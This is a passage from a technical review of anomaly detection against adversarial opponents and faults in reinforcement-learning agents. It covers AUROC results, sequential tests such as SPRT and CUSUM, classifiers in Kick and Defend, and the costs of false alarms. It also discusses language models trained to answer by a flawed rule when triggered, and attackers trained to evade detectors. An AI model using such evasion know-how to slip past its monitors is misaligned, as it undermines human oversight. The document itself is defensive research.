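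AUROC varied widely around these averages, depending on the fault. When the observations jumped to a different range, kernel density reached an AUROC of 0.997 and Mahalanobis distance 0.981. When the main engine's effect changed but the other engines worked normally, the best detector reached only 0.636. The dynamics model's AUROC also rose from 0.608 to 0.927 as one fault in the lander's dynamics grew from mild to severe. An attacker who can do enough harm with a mild disturbance would therefore be much harder to detect.

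#### Comparing the same timesteps

Calculating these figures by comparing scores before and after the fault can be misleading, because a lander behaves differently near the ground than in the air, so its score can rise during a normal episode. To measure this effect, Mittag and colleagues took fault-free episodes and labelled everything after the usual starting point of the fault as anomalous. The Lyapunov detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories drift apart, reached an AUROC of 0.812 on these episodes by distinguishing late timesteps from early ones.

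One control is to run a clean episode from the same random starting conditions and compare scores at the same timesteps. If the fault begins at timestep 166, the faulty episode's scores from then on are compared with clean scores from timestep 166 onwards, so both groups cover the same part of an episode. With this control, the Lyapunov detector's AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539, which is close to chance, while the dynamics model's fell only from 0.935 to 0.874.

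Experiments with adversarial opponents need a similar control for timestep. Episodes against an adversary may end sooner or later than ordinary ones, so the two sets of recordings can contain different proportions of early and late play, which could account for part of the gap in average likelihood. However, matching timesteps does not separate the cause of a failure from its consequences. Once a fault has sent the lander off course, flagging its unusual position also counts as a detection, just as flagging a runner's fall would.

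#### Good separation and late alarms

The dynamics model separated faulty from clean timesteps best but was the slowest to raise an alarm, because Mittag and colleagues set its threshold at the highest score in held-out clean play. For one fault that enlarged every movement of the lander, the model had an AUROC of 0.927 but took 297 timesteps on average to raise an alarm. The detector based on recent statistics had an AUROC of 0.899 and took 27 timesteps.

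A short delay can result from frequent false alarms, because a detector that raises many of them will soon raise one after the fault too. For the fault in the main engine, the cumulative-sum detector, which adds up deviations over time, had the shortest delay of the eight, but its AUROC was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing.

A detector with a high AUROC can still raise too many false alarms to be usable. When an engine command became stuck, the kernel density detector had an AUROC of 0.919, but it flagged 51% of clean timesteps when set to catch 95% of faulty ones. All these results come from one agent in one game, so small differences between detectors mean little.

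### Language models that answer by a flawed rule

EleutherAI tried the approach on a much larger network. It trained the language model Mistral 7B to answer questions correctly when the prompt contained one set of names and by a flawed rule when it contained another. The detectors learned from activations on easy questions with the first set of names and had to recognise flawed answering on hard questions. Mahalanobis distance had an average AUROC of 0.871 across ten tasks, scoring at least 0.988 on seven and not far above chance on the other three. Using more names made some tasks harder, possibly because a wider range of normal behaviour hides anomalies, but the evidence for this is weak because the team varied both sets of names and made the comparison with an earlier detector. In EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2*, the same methods did poorly on every non-arithmetic task with another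 model, Llama 3.1 8B, although the model still followed the flawed rule. A normalising flow, a density model that can represent far more complicated shapes than a Gaussian, did no better than Mahalanobis distance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025), a later paper on this work, reports good results on some tasks but no detector that works across all models and tasks.

### What carries over to opponents in games

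The false-alarm rates carry over least to games against new opponents. Vyas and colleagues measured their 3% rate on new layouts of the same lava world, and Mittag and colleagues used the same lander under the same physics. Neither experiment included anything like the unfamiliar sumo wrestlers that looked abnormal despite being benign. EleutherAI changed the normal cases from easy questions in fitting to hard ones in testing, but that is a poor substitute for introducing a new opponent.

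Detection rates for backdoors are also hard to apply to adversarial opponents. Training a network to respond to a trigger may leave a clearer trace in its activations than an opponent does when it exploits an accidental weakness. The trace could also be fainter, because an attacker who controls training could try to keep it small. The results on doctored Atari screens offer some evidence that inputs optimised to mislead a network shift its activations a long way, but that attacker could alter every pixel, whereas an opponent can only move its own body.

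The dynamics model succeeded in LunarLander, but a similar model might not work against opponents. In *Guaranteeing Out-Of-Distribution Detection in Deep RL via Transition Estimation*, Prashant, Easwaran and colleagues (2025) distinguish between states that an agent rarely met in training and environments that respond differently to its actions. A new opponent can cause both. A model that predicts the opponent's next movement may flag every new opponent, including harmless ones, whereas one that predicts only the physics should fail to flag an adversary.

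Prashant and colleagues also set their threshold by conformal prediction, which ranks a new prediction error among errors from clean play. They describe this as guaranteeing a rate of detection, but clean data can only calibrate the false-alarm rate, so the method cannot guarantee that a detector will catch any given share of adversaries.

In a side experiment by EleutherAI, Mahalanobis distance detected adversarial images with an AUROC of about 0.8 in a standard image classifier, but did no better than chance in one trained to resist such images. If the same holds for game-playing agents, retraining a victim against known adversaries could make the remaining attacks harder to detect from its activations. Nobody seems to have tested this on the retrained runners.

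The finding most likely to carry over to adversarial opponents is that using several timesteps improves detection. In the robot games, adding a measure of abrupt change raised the detection rate from about half of triggered episodes to about nine in ten. In LunarLander, statistics over recent timesteps did better on average than either density or distance at a single timestep. An adversarial opponent is present from the start of the match, so there may be no sudden switch to detect, but its effect on the victim could still build up or fluctuate in ways that a single timestep would not show.

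## Judging an opponent over a whole match

If a single flagged timestep is enough to raise an alarm, false alarms become more likely the longer a match lasts. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per timestep, a match of 300 independent timesteps has a 95% chance of at least one false alarm. Kick and Defend episodes against adversarial goalkeepers last about 300 timesteps on average.

The defender could raise the threshold until a whole match of 300 timesteps has only a 1% chance of a false alarm. The detector could then wrongly flag only about 1 timestep in 30,000, and it would miss mild anomalies. Suppose normal anomaly scores follow a bell curve and an adversary raises every score by one standard deviation. The stricter detector would flag only 0.14% of adversarial timesteps and would raise no alarm in about two thirds of matches. Yet the average score over a match would be 17 standard errors above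 normal, so a defender who averaged the scores would almost certainly detect the adversary.

### Adding up the evidence

The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945, updates a running total after every observation and stops as soon as the total is high or low enough. Let $x_s$ record whether the detector flagged timestep $s$. The total after $t$ timesteps is

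$$\Lambda_t = \sum_{s=1}^{t} \ln \frac{P(x_s \mid \text{adversarial})}{P(x_s \mid \text{benign})}$$

As an invented example, suppose the detector flags 5% of timesteps against benign opponents and 20% against adversarial ones. A flag is four times as likely under attack, so it adds $\ln 4 = 1.386$ to the total. A timestep without a flag is slightly less likely under attack, so it adds $\ln(0.80/0.95) = -0.172$.

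The defender raises an alarm when the evidence favours an adversary by 100 to 1 (a total of 4.61). They accept the opponent as benign when the evidence favours a benign opponent by 20 to 1 (a total of −3.00). Four flags in a row are enough to raise an alarm, and 18 timesteps without a flag at the start of a match are enough to accept the opponent.

These two limits keep false alarms to at most 1% and misses to at most 5%. The likelihood ratio $e^{\Lambda_t}$ starts at 1. Against a benign opponent, each timestep multiplies it by 4 with probability 0.05 and by 0.842 with probability 0.95, and the average of these factors is exactly 1. The ratio therefore behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with 1 coin, bets at fair odds, and can never go into debt. Such a gambler reaches 100 coins at most 1% of the time, however long they play. The same argument with the two kinds of opponent swapped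 gives the 5% bound on misses.

Against an adversary, the total rises on average by $0.2 \times 1.386 - 0.8 \times 0.172 = 0.140$ per timestep, so it reaches the alarm limit of 4.61 after about $4.61/0.140 = 33$ timesteps. The true average is a little higher because the last flag usually carries the total past the limit. *Anytime Detection of Strategic Deviations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) proves an upper bound on this average, which is 43 timesteps here. The test accepts a benign opponent after about 32 timesteps. A fixed-length test would need more than 60 timesteps for the same error rates.

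The test's weak point is its assumed flag rate of 20%, because a defender cannot know how often an unfamiliar adversary will set off flags. If the true rate is 10%, the total drifts slightly downwards and the test will usually accept the adversary as benign. To address this, Gauthier and colleagues average the likelihood ratios for several possible opponents. With rates of 10%, 20% and 40%, the average is at least a third of the ratio for the correct rate, so averaging at most triples the ratio needed for an alarm. An alarm against the 10% adversary would then take about 276 independent timesteps. The wait is long mostly because the signal is weak. In the small grid games that Gauthier and colleagues simulated, halving the size of a deviation made detection take about four times as long.

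### When timesteps repeat one another

These figures all assume every timestep brings new information, but neighbouring timesteps are much alike. If only every tenth timestep brings new information, the 33 timesteps become about 330. The median episode against an adversarial goalkeeper lasts only 272.5 timesteps, so the alarm would often come too late or not at all. Long delays also occur in practice. In LunarLander, Mittag and colleagues measured average delays of 49 to 272 timesteps.

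Running the test as if the timesteps were independent is worse than waiting. Suppose the detector flags either all ten timesteps in a block or none of them. One flagged block is then enough to raise an alarm, and two unflagged blocks are enough to accept the opponent, so the test always ends within two blocks. The false-alarm rate is $1 - 0.95^2$, or about 10%, instead of the planned 1%. The test also misses $0.8^2 = 64\%$ of adversaries instead of the planned 5%.

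In principle, the defender can correct for this by calculating how likely each flag is given what has just happened. If benign play produces a second flag 90% of the time after a first one, the second flag should add almost no evidence that the opponent is adversarial. Gauthier and colleagues' guarantee against false alarms allows for this dependence, but it requires the correct probabilities, which they assume the monitor has. Estimating them for a neural network's activations would be much harder.

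### Attacks that begin late

An opponent might play normally for a while before attacking. After 100 timesteps of benign play, the total in the example would have fallen to about −9.4. Wald's test would almost certainly have accepted the opponent as benign by then. Even if the defender kept adding to the total, an attack that started then would take about 100 timesteps to raise it to the alarm level.

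The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page published in 1954, removes this head start by never letting the total fall below zero:

$$W_t = \max\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \ln \frac{P(x_t \mid \text{adversarial})}{P(x_t \mid \text{benign})}\right)$$

It raises an alarm when $W_t$ reaches a threshold. A long stretch of good behaviour no longer counts in the opponent's favour, but an attack can now start at any timestep, and each possible start adds a chance of a false alarm. In a match of 300 timesteps, a threshold of $\ln 100$ would no longer limit false alarms to 1%, but $\ln 30{,}000$ would, because each of the 300 possible starting points then has at most a 1 in 30,000 chance of producing one. With that threshold, the test takes about 74 independent timesteps to catch the adversary instead of 33.

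CUSUM in this form also needs a model of adversarial play. *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies CUSUM to errors in predicting how road users will move, and models the errors with one mixture of Gaussians before a change and another after it. A defender who has recorded only ordinary play has the data to fit only the first mixture.

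Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, do not need the second model. They replace the log-likelihood ratio with the anomaly score minus its average in normal play, so the sum grows whenever scores stay above average. To set the threshold, they run the sum over held-back normal episodes, record its highest value in each, and choose the level that only 1% of episodes exceed. This also accounts for the correlation between timesteps, since the held-back episodes are correlated in the same way as real matches. The defender needs many episodes, because with 100 the threshold depends on the one or two highest values.

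Nasvytis and colleagues tested CUSUM on faults that are hard to detect from single timesteps. They added noise to an agent's observations and, partway through an episode, made the noise correlated over time without making it larger. In the simplest version of the test, a detector based on errors in predicting the next state had an AUROC of 0.51, and even with CUSUM added, it raised no alarm before the 200-timestep episodes ended. Their own detector, which computes statistics over the last ten timesteps, had an AUROC of 0.89 and, with CUSUM, raised an alarm after about 20 timesteps. CUSUM can only accumulate a signal that is already in the scores, so it would miss an adversary that leaves every timestep's score normal.

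The threshold may have been set too low. In the published pseudocode, the sum resets to zero during detection but not while setting the threshold. A sum with resets is never lower than one without, so if the experiments followed the pseudocode, the false-alarm rate may have been above the intended 1%. An earlier benchmark, *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (2021), also ran CUSUM on anomaly scores in reinforcement learning and found "quite large" false-alarm rates. It concludes that better tuning might help somewhat, but the problem probably needs a different approach.

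Nobody seems to have applied either test to a victim's activations during adversarial play. Caulfield Curley and colleagues instead trained a neural network to combine the timesteps.

### Classifiers trained on labelled attacks

Caulfield Curley and colleagues trained their classifiers to predict from a kicker's activations whether its opponent was one of three adversarial goalkeepers or one of three ordinary ones.

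Caulfield Curley and colleagues' single-timestep classifiers did poorly. A random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees, labelled 71% of test timesteps correctly, compared with 99.9% of those it had trained on. The other three methods reached 65%, 64% and 57%. Even these figures may overstate how well the classifiers worked. Adversarial episodes lasted 296 timesteps on average and ordinary ones 184, so about 62% of all timesteps came from adversarial play. The researchers do not mention balancing the two groups. If they didn't, a classifier that always answered "adversarial" would have beaten the weakest method and come close to two of the others.

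Reading episodes as sequences made detection much more accurate. A recurrent network (an LSTM with 100 units), which carries a memory from one timestep to the next, was trained with one label per episode. It classified 98.0% of test episodes correctly.

A verdict at the end of a match comes too late to help the kicker, so the researchers also ran the detector during play. At every timestep, it processed all the activations so far and produced a number between 0 (adversarial) and 1 (ordinary). The researchers averaged the last 35 outputs and gave a verdict of "adversarial" if the average fell below 0.05 or "ordinary" if it rose above 0.8. Otherwise, they gave no verdict and continued to the next timestep. On 250 recorded test episodes, this method identified 98.4% of adversarial goalkeepers and wrongly flagged one ordinary goalkeeper. Five episodes ended without a verdict, three of them in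 fewer than 40 timesteps.

Correct verdicts on attackers came after 36% of the episode on average, or roughly 106 timesteps at the average length of those episodes. Correct verdicts on ordinary goalkeepers came after 64%, or roughly 118 timesteps. The percentages differ much more than the timesteps because episodes with attackers are longer. The timing also varied widely. The system had given a verdict in only 109 of the 250 cases after 40% of the episode, and in 204 after 80%.

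Finally, they built the classifier into the kickers, which then played 4,500 new episodes against each type of goalkeeper. The table gives the share of episodes with each outcome, and the rest ended undecided.

| Test | Input | Attackers caught | Attackers judged ordinary | Ordinary goalkeepers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded episodes | Activations | 98.4% | 0% | 0.8% |
| Recorded episodes | Observations | 96.9% | 0% | 0% |
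| New matches | Activations | 92.4% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
| New matches | Observations | 90.4% | 0% | 0% |

The detection rate per episode was 92.4% and the false-alarm rate was 2.6% with activations as input. The verdicts came early enough to be useful, since the kickers won more often once they acted on them.

The detector did worse in the new matches than in the recorded ones, and Caulfield Curley and colleagues do not explain why. The difference is unlikely to be chance, because if the true share of attackers judged ordinary were 4.8%, the probability of seeing none among the 125 or so attackers in the recorded test would be only about 0.2%. In the new matches, the researchers required an average above 0.9 for a verdict of "ordinary", which should have reduced these mistakes. The recorded results may look too good partly because the researchers compared different thresholds on what appear to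 be the same 250 episodes they then reported.

### What the network may have learned

The more serious doubt is whether the network learned to recognise attacks in general or just these six goalkeepers. The same three attackers and three ordinary goalkeepers appear in the training data, the recorded test and the new matches, so a network that had learned only each goalkeeper's habits could score just as well. The recordings would allow a better test, in which the network is trained on two goalkeepers of each type and then has to label the third. *Know Your Enemy*, the shorter account of the work, does not resolve the doubt because it uses the same six goalkeepers.

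The labels depend on which goalkeeper is playing, not on how much it harms the kicker. Some pairings of adversarial goalkeeper and kicker did much less harm than others, but the network was trained to classify all of them as adversarial. This training rewards the network for recognising a style of play, such as writhing on the ground, whether or not the kicker is confused.

Episode length could also have helped the network, since a match that has lasted 300 timesteps is more likely to involve an attacker. This probably explains only a small part of the accuracy. Both types of episode ranged from 1 to 500 timesteps, so length alone could hardly give 98% accuracy, and most live verdicts on attackers came when many ordinary matches would still have been going on. Cutting every recording to its first 100 timesteps would remove this effect.

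The only test with an opponent that was strange but not hostile used a goalkeeper that moved at random. Caulfield Curley and colleagues recorded 500 episodes against it, added some of them to the training data as a third category, and retrained the networks. The network that read activations separated ordinary play from the other two categories well, but it told random and adversarial play apart with only 68% accuracy. If the two were equally common in the test, guessing would give 50%. So even with labelled examples of both, the network mostly learned to recognise abnormal play. More recordings of random play might have helped, since the training data contained far fewer of those than of adversarial play.

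The paper suggests leaving random play out of future training. This would make the classifier's task easier, but random play is the only category that resembles a harmless, unfamiliar opponent. The study includes no ordinary goalkeeper that the network had not trained on, so the 2.6% false-alarm rate applies only to three familiar goalkeepers, and the rate for a new one is unknown.

### Labelled attacks or a model of ordinary play

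Unlike a density model, a classifier needs examples of attacks. The defender can generate these by training adversaries against their own victim. Gleave and colleagues trained their adversaries in only hours, so a defender could produce dozens.

The next attacker may not resemble the examples. A classifier learns a boundary between the two groups in its training data, and an opponent unlike either could fall on either side. After KataGo's developer trained it on a known attack, researchers soon found a variation that worked, and a classifier trained on the original attack might also have missed the variation. A density model is not fitted to any particular attack, so it is more likely to detect a new kind, provided that the attack makes the activations unusual.

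A classifier may, however, handle new benign opponents better than a density model, which treats everything rare as suspicious. If the training data include enough strange but harmless opponents, the classifier can learn that some rare activations are harmless. In the earlier example of a runner that either sidesteps or flails, a classifier trained on both kinds of opponent could flag only the flailing, which the density model could not do at any threshold. This requires a wide range of benign opponents, and three goalkeepers are far too few.

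A defender can combine the two approaches. They could fit a density model to ordinary play, add up its scores over the match, and use adversaries they built themselves only to choose how to add up the scores, such as the slack in a CUSUM or the length of an averaging window. With so few choices to make, the detector is less likely to learn the habits of particular attackers. The defender should still test it on opponents of both types that played no part in building it.

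An attacker can also train against the detector. Caulfield Curley and colleagues propose penalising an adversary whenever a classifier recognises it, which they expect would lead to something like feinting in sport, but they did not try this.

### Why use activations at all?

The activations contain no information about the opponent that the observations lack, and the results of Caulfield Curley and colleagues fit this. Their recurrent network labelled 98.4% of episodes correctly from the 384 observations and 98.0% from the 128 activations. In the 9,000 new matches, the version using observations made no wrong verdicts, though it reached no verdict on more attackers than the version using activations. It also cleared ordinary goalkeepers sooner, after 36% of the episode on average instead of 64%.

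Observations are also easier to interpret than activations. Caulfield Curley and colleagues shuffled the values of one observation at a time to see which ones the network relied on. The rotation of the goalkeeper's knees, abdomen and right shoulder mattered most, although shuffling a single observation never changed the accuracy by much more than one percentage point. A defender would learn very little from finding that the network relied on activation 99 of 128.

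They argue for using activations mainly because a classifier trained on them might transfer more easily to other tasks. They add that a real self-driving car will not receive exact measurements of every joint in a pedestrian's body.

Neither argument is convincing as it stands. Units can play different roles in separately trained networks, so there is no obvious reason why a classifier trained on one victim's activations should work on another's. Observations, by contrast, mean the same thing for every kicker. The classifier did handle three kickers at once, but it had been trained on all three. Testing it on a fourth would be a simple check. The car's activations are computed from its imperfect camera images, so they cannot restore detail that the camera missed. They can, however, describe the scene more compactly than millions of pixels do, using features the network learned for driving.

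The argument for using activations is stronger when the detector is a density model. A classifier trained on labels can learn to ignore observations unrelated to the attack, which may be why it did equally well with both inputs. A density model has no labels, so it gives unusual values the same weight whether or not the observation is relevant. The victim's network has already filtered out some of the irrelevant detail, but whether this helps in practice is an open question. Answering it would require fitting one density model to observations and another to activations, then comparing them on the same opponents.

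### Watching actions and results

A defender can also look beyond the victim's network. In a cooperative team, the members can check whether one of them is behaving as it should. Kazari, Shereen and Dán (2023), in *Decentralized Anomaly Detection in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study an attacker who takes control of one team member. The other members each run a network that predicts the probability of that member's next action, and they compute the score

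$$z_t = \ln \frac{p(a_t)}{\max_a p(a)}$$

where $a_t$ is the action it actually took. The score is 0 for the most expected action and falls as the action becomes more surprising. Dividing by the highest probability matters because in some situations nobody could predict the action with confidence, and a wrong guess there means little.

The detector averages its score over the match and raises an alarm if the average falls too low. In two StarCraft II battles where the attacker chose a team member's actions directly, the AUROC per episode rounded to 1.0, and in a game of tag it was 0.98. In the larger battle, the alarm came within 10 timesteps on average, with almost no false alarms. Averaging over a short window worked less well because a few surprising actions in a row are common in normal play. The threshold then has to be very low to avoid false alarms, so the detector takes longer to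 react.

Kazari, Shereen and Dán later extended the method to continuous actions, such as forces on joints, in *Distributed Detection of Adversarial Attacks in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). The predicted distribution is a Gaussian, and the score is minus half the squared Mahalanobis distance between the predicted and actual actions. If the predictions are right, the score averages $-d/2$ in every game situation, where $d$ is the number of values in an action. This constant average makes the score suitable for CUSUM, which they run in both directions to also flag unusually predictable behaviour. They acknowledge that successive scores are not independent, but the method still works well. Against the most damaging attacks, the AUROC was at least 0.99 in all four games. For random actions in a game where five walking robots carry a package, replacing a moving average with CUSUM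 raised the AUROC from 0.68 to 0.995.

Kazari and colleagues also trained attackers to keep the detector's score near its normal average, an experiment that work on adversarial opponents lacks. In the package game, one such attacker did almost nine tenths as much damage as an unrestricted one, and the AUROC fell from 0.996 to 0.929. The earlier version of the detector did not always perform this well. In a food-collecting game, it caught an evasive attacker in only about 20% of episodes, although the attacker did as much harm as an unrestricted one. They suggest that a small change in behaviour can do great damage when a task requires very precise cooperation.

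Predicting actions works in a team because the defender knows how each member normally plays. In a competitive game, a model trained on other opponents would predict a new opponent's actions poorly whether or not it was hostile, because each opponent plays in its own way. The method would mainly suit a player who meets the same opponents repeatedly and wants to know if one of them has changed.

The simplest signal is whether the player is winning. *Towards Efficient Detection and Optimal Response against Sophisticated Opponents* (Yang, Hao and colleagues, 2018) describes Bayes-ToMoP, a game-playing method that keeps a library of known opponent strategies and a good reply to each. It tracks its win rate over a fixed number of recent episodes. When none of its replies works, the rate drops below a threshold, and the method treats the opponent's strategy as new and starts learning a reply to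 it. Counting more episodes makes detection more reliable but slower.

A falling win rate measures harm directly, unlike an anomaly score, and an unfamiliar but harmless opponent does not trigger it. But the victim has to lose several matches first. The runner in You Shall Not Pass loses 47% of episodes to an ordinary blocker and 86% to the adversary. At those rates, Wald's test would need about 14 episodes on average to favour the adversary by 100 to 1. This may be acceptable in an online game but is too slow for a self-driving car. The win rate also does not distinguish an adversary from a better opponent, which requires a different response.

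## What a false alarm costs

The harm from a false alarm is whatever the victim loses by using its fallback against an opponent it could have played normally. Gleave and colleagues tested one possible fallback, masking, which replaces the opponent's observed position with a fixed value typical of the start of an episode. The victim still senses its own body but can't see the opponent. This protects it from an adversary whose attack depends on being seen, but it also hides ordinary opponents that the victim needs to see.

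Both effects are large in You Shall Not Pass. The table shows how often the runner won, with 1,000 episodes for each pairing.

| Opponent | Runner that sees its opponent | Masked runner | Effect of masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial blocker | 14% | 99% | +85 points |
| Ordinary blocker | 53% | 22% | −31 points |

Masking the runner cuts the adversarial blocker's win rate from 86% to 1% but raises the ordinary blocker's from 47% to 78%. The defender therefore has to judge which kind of blocker the runner is facing before deciding whether to mask it.

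### When an alarm justifies masking

Let $q$ be the probability, given an alarm, that the blocker is adversarial. Masking changes the runner's expected win rate by $85q - 31(1-q)$ percentage points, which is positive when

$$q > \frac{31}{31+85} \approx 0.27$$

The defender should therefore mask only if the probability of an adversary is above about 27%. For any other fallback, the threshold is $C/(C+G)$, where $C$ is the loss from a needless switch and $G$ is the gain from a correct one.

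A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false, because a correct mask gains almost three times as much as a needless one loses. But when attackers are rare, the share of false alarms can easily be too high. Suppose the runner plays 10,000 matches, 1% of them against the adversary, and the detector flags 95% of adversarial matches and 3% of ordinary ones. It raises 95 true alarms and 297 false ones, so only 24% of its alarms are true. Masking wins about 81 extra matches against the adversary but loses about 92 against ordinary blockers, so the runner would do slightly better without the detector.

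The false-alarm rate at which gains and losses cancel is

$$f^* = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \cdot \frac{d\,G}{C}$$

where $\pi$ is the share of matches against adversaries and $d$ is the detection rate per match. The table compares two values of $\pi$ for the same detector.

| Matches against adversaries | Alarms that are true | Change in wins per 10,000 matches | Break-even false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
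| 1% | 24% | −11 | 2.6% |
| 0.1% | 3% | −85 | 0.26% |

The same costs determine how much evidence a sequential test should require. Raising the probability of an adversary from 1% to 27% takes a likelihood ratio of about 36, and raising it from 0.1% to 27% takes about 364. A test that raises an alarm at a likelihood ratio of 100 is therefore stricter than necessary when the starting probability is 1% and too lenient when it is 0.1%.

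The average win rate may be the wrong measure for a defender who fears a targeted attack. If 1% of matches are against the adversary, even a perfect detector raises the average by only 0.85 points. But an attacker may choose the matches that matter most, or play the same victim hundreds of times. The detector in the example raises the runner's win rate against the adversary from 14% to 95% and lowers its win rate against ordinary blockers from 53% to 52%. Many defenders would accept that trade even if it lowered their average win rate.

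### How reliable the 27% threshold is

The calculation assumes that no match ends in a draw. The rules of You Shall Not Pass guarantee this, since the blocker wins whenever the runner fails to reach the line. The win rates for the two sides also add up to 100% in slides by Gleave and colleagues. The slides list the ordinary blocker's win rate against the unmasked runner as 48% instead of 47%, which would lower the threshold to 26%.

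Sumo is less simple because matches can end in a draw. Under the original rules, a match was also a tie if a wrestler fell before its opponent had touched it. Gleave and colleagues counted this as a loss for the wrestler that fell. If a tie is worth half a win, falling untouched hurts the wrestler less under the original rules, so masking helps less by preventing it.

With 1,000 episodes per pairing, sampling error alone puts the threshold between about 24% and 29%. A bigger problem is that the figures come from one runner, one ordinary blocker and one adversary. The runner had trained with that blocker, whereas false alarms would mainly involve opponents new to the victim. Against a capable new opponent, the loss from masking could be larger or smaller than 31 points, depending partly on how well the runner plays when it can see that opponent.

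### Detection and masking in Kick and Defend

Caulfield Curley and colleagues ran the only experiment that combines detection with masking. Once their classifier flagged the goalkeeper as adversarial, the kicker saw the goalkeeper's starting position instead of its true position for the rest of the episode. The table shows the kickers' win rates over the nine pairings of kicker and adversarial goalkeeper, with 500 episodes for each pairing.

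| Kicker's defence | Average | Lowest pairing | Highest pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3% | 24.8% | 65.2% |
| Masking, using observations | 72.1% | 58.8% | 81.4% |
| Masking, using activations | 72.5% | 63.2% | 84.8% |

The gain of about 17 points is far too large to be due to chance, but the difference between the two detectors could be. The paper does not report how the kickers would have done if masked from the first timestep, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain they achieved.

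The kicker's starting win rate is also puzzlingly high. In the slides by Gleave and colleagues, an adversarial goalkeeper wins 93% of episodes, so the kicker wins at most 7%. Caulfield Curley and colleagues used adversaries from the same project, but their kicker won 24.8% even in its worst pairing. They do not explain the difference.

They also do not report how often the kickers beat ordinary goalkeepers with the detector running, so nobody has measured how much its false alarms lower the win rate. The drop has an upper limit, though, because a detector changes only the episodes in which it raises an alarm. The version using activations wrongly flagged 2.6% of episodes against ordinary goalkeepers, so even if masking turned every one of those episodes from a win into a loss, the kicker's win rate against them would fall by only 2.6 points. If needless masking lowered the win rate in the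 flagged episodes by 31 points, as in You Shall Not Pass, the win rate against ordinary goalkeepers would fall by 0.8 points. The detector would then raise the kicker's win rate across all opponents if more than about 4% of them were adversarial.

That limit holds only for the three ordinary goalkeepers in the training data. If the detector flagged half of all episodes against new goalkeepers, and each needless mask again lost the kicker 31 points, the kicker would lose an average of 15.5 points against them. The detector would then be worthwhile only if almost half of the kicker's opponents were adversarial.

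Missing an attacker seems worse than raising a false alarm. In You Shall Not Pass, the victim loses 85 points when it misses an adversary, compared with 31 for a false alarm. Caulfield Curley and colleagues argue that a miss matters less because a kicker that doesn't mask will probably lose anyway, but masking could have prevented that loss. False alarms still matter because ordinary opponents may be much more common.

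### Alarms that come too late

The figures for You Shall Not Pass come from a runner that was blind from the first timestep, but a real detector needs time to gather evidence. If late alarms halved the gain from a correct mask but left the harm from a needless one unchanged, the defender would need to be 42% sure it faced an adversary before masking, instead of 27%. If 1% of opponents were adversaries, the break-even false-alarm rate would drop from 2.6% to 1.3%. Late false alarms might also do less harm, since the runner would play blind for less of the match, but no experiment has measured either effect.

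In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) measured when it becomes too late for a robot to recover, using simulated robots that move objects in response to written instructions. They saved the complete state of the simulation every few timesteps, then restarted it many times from each saved point. In some restarts the robot continued. In others it first made a scripted recovery movement, in which it paused, sometimes lowered and released the object, and drew back its arm. They counted a saved point as recoverable if a deliberately cautious estimate of the chance of success was at least 50%.

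For one robot controller, only 14 of 66 failed episodes had any point from which the robot could recover by continuing as it was. That number rose to 34 when the robot could also use a scripted recovery, and the last recoverable point typically came at step 64 of 220. A monitor that checked for lack of progress raised its alarms on failures at step 133 on average. The monitor's design only partly explains this lateness, because the chance to recover often disappears early. Alarms raised at random times also came too late in about 73% of recoverable failures.

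The same method would work for masking. A defender could save an episode against the adversary at every timestep, restart the runner from each point with and without the mask, and find the last point at which masking still helps. Restarting episodes against an ordinary blocker in the same way would show how the harm from a false alarm depends on when it occurs.

### Switching back after an alarm

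After a verdict that the opponent is adversarial, the kicker in Kick and Defend stays blind for the rest of the episode, so one wrong verdict can lose it the match. A reversible switch would limit the damage by letting the kicker see again once the evidence changes. It would also help against an opponent that behaves strangely until the victim goes blind and then plays normally.

But masking the opponent's position interferes with a detector that reads the victim's activations, because those activations then contain little information about what the opponent is doing. The anomaly score could return to normal while the adversary is still writhing on the ground. The defender would then remove the mask, the adversary would disrupt the victim's play again, and the cycle would repeat.

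To avoid this, the defender could run a second copy of the victim's network on the true observations and use it only for detection. For kickers and wrestlers, the copy would need its own memory of earlier timesteps. A detector that reads the observations directly doesn't have this problem if it receives them before masking.

Frequent switching can itself be harmful, because two controllers that each work well alone can make a system unstable when they alternate quickly. *Regret-Guaranteed Safe Switching* (2026), which studies linear systems with unknown dynamics, computes a minimum dwell time, the shortest time the system must stay in one mode before switching. A game-playing victim could follow a similar rule, or it could use two thresholds, masking when the probability of an adversary passes 27% and unmasking only when it falls below, say, 10%. Either rule prolongs each false alarm, so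 the delay should be no longer than stability requires.

### Milder fallbacks

A detector can tolerate more false alarms if its fallback does less harm against ordinary opponents. One candidate is the runner that Gleave and colleagues retrained against both the adversary and the ordinary blocker. If an alarm switched play from the original runner to this one, a correct switch would gain about 77 points and a needless one would lose 9.

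The defender could then switch as soon as the probability of an adversary passed about 10%. If 1% of opponents were adversaries and the detector caught 95% of them, the break-even false-alarm rate would rise from 2.6% to about 8%. With the detector that made the defender lose 11 more matches in 10,000 under masking, the defender would now win about 46 more.

Newly trained adversaries can beat the retrained fallback runner too. An opponent trained against the complete system, including its detector and fallback, might learn to beat both runners. Masking protects against a wider range of attacks because it hides the opponent's posture from the network, but an opponent can still trip a runner that cannot see it.

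Some safeguards are mild enough to leave on all the time, so they need no detector. One example is the rule that stops KataGo from passing when passing would lose the game. Wang and colleagues note that this rule makes KataGo keep playing after a game is clearly decided, which frustrates human opponents.

### A switch for a particle accelerator

In *Mahalanobis-Guided Latent OOD Detection for Hybrid ES-DRL Control in Time-Varying Systems*, Saxena and Scheinker (2026) use an anomaly score to choose between two controllers for a simulated particle accelerator. One controller, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the strengths of 22 magnets that focus the beam. It works quickly in familiar conditions but can fail when the equipment drifts. The fallback is extremum seeking, which keeps adjusting the magnets in small steps according to a measured score of beam quality. It needs no model of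 the accelerator, but it can be slow and may settle on a mediocre setting.

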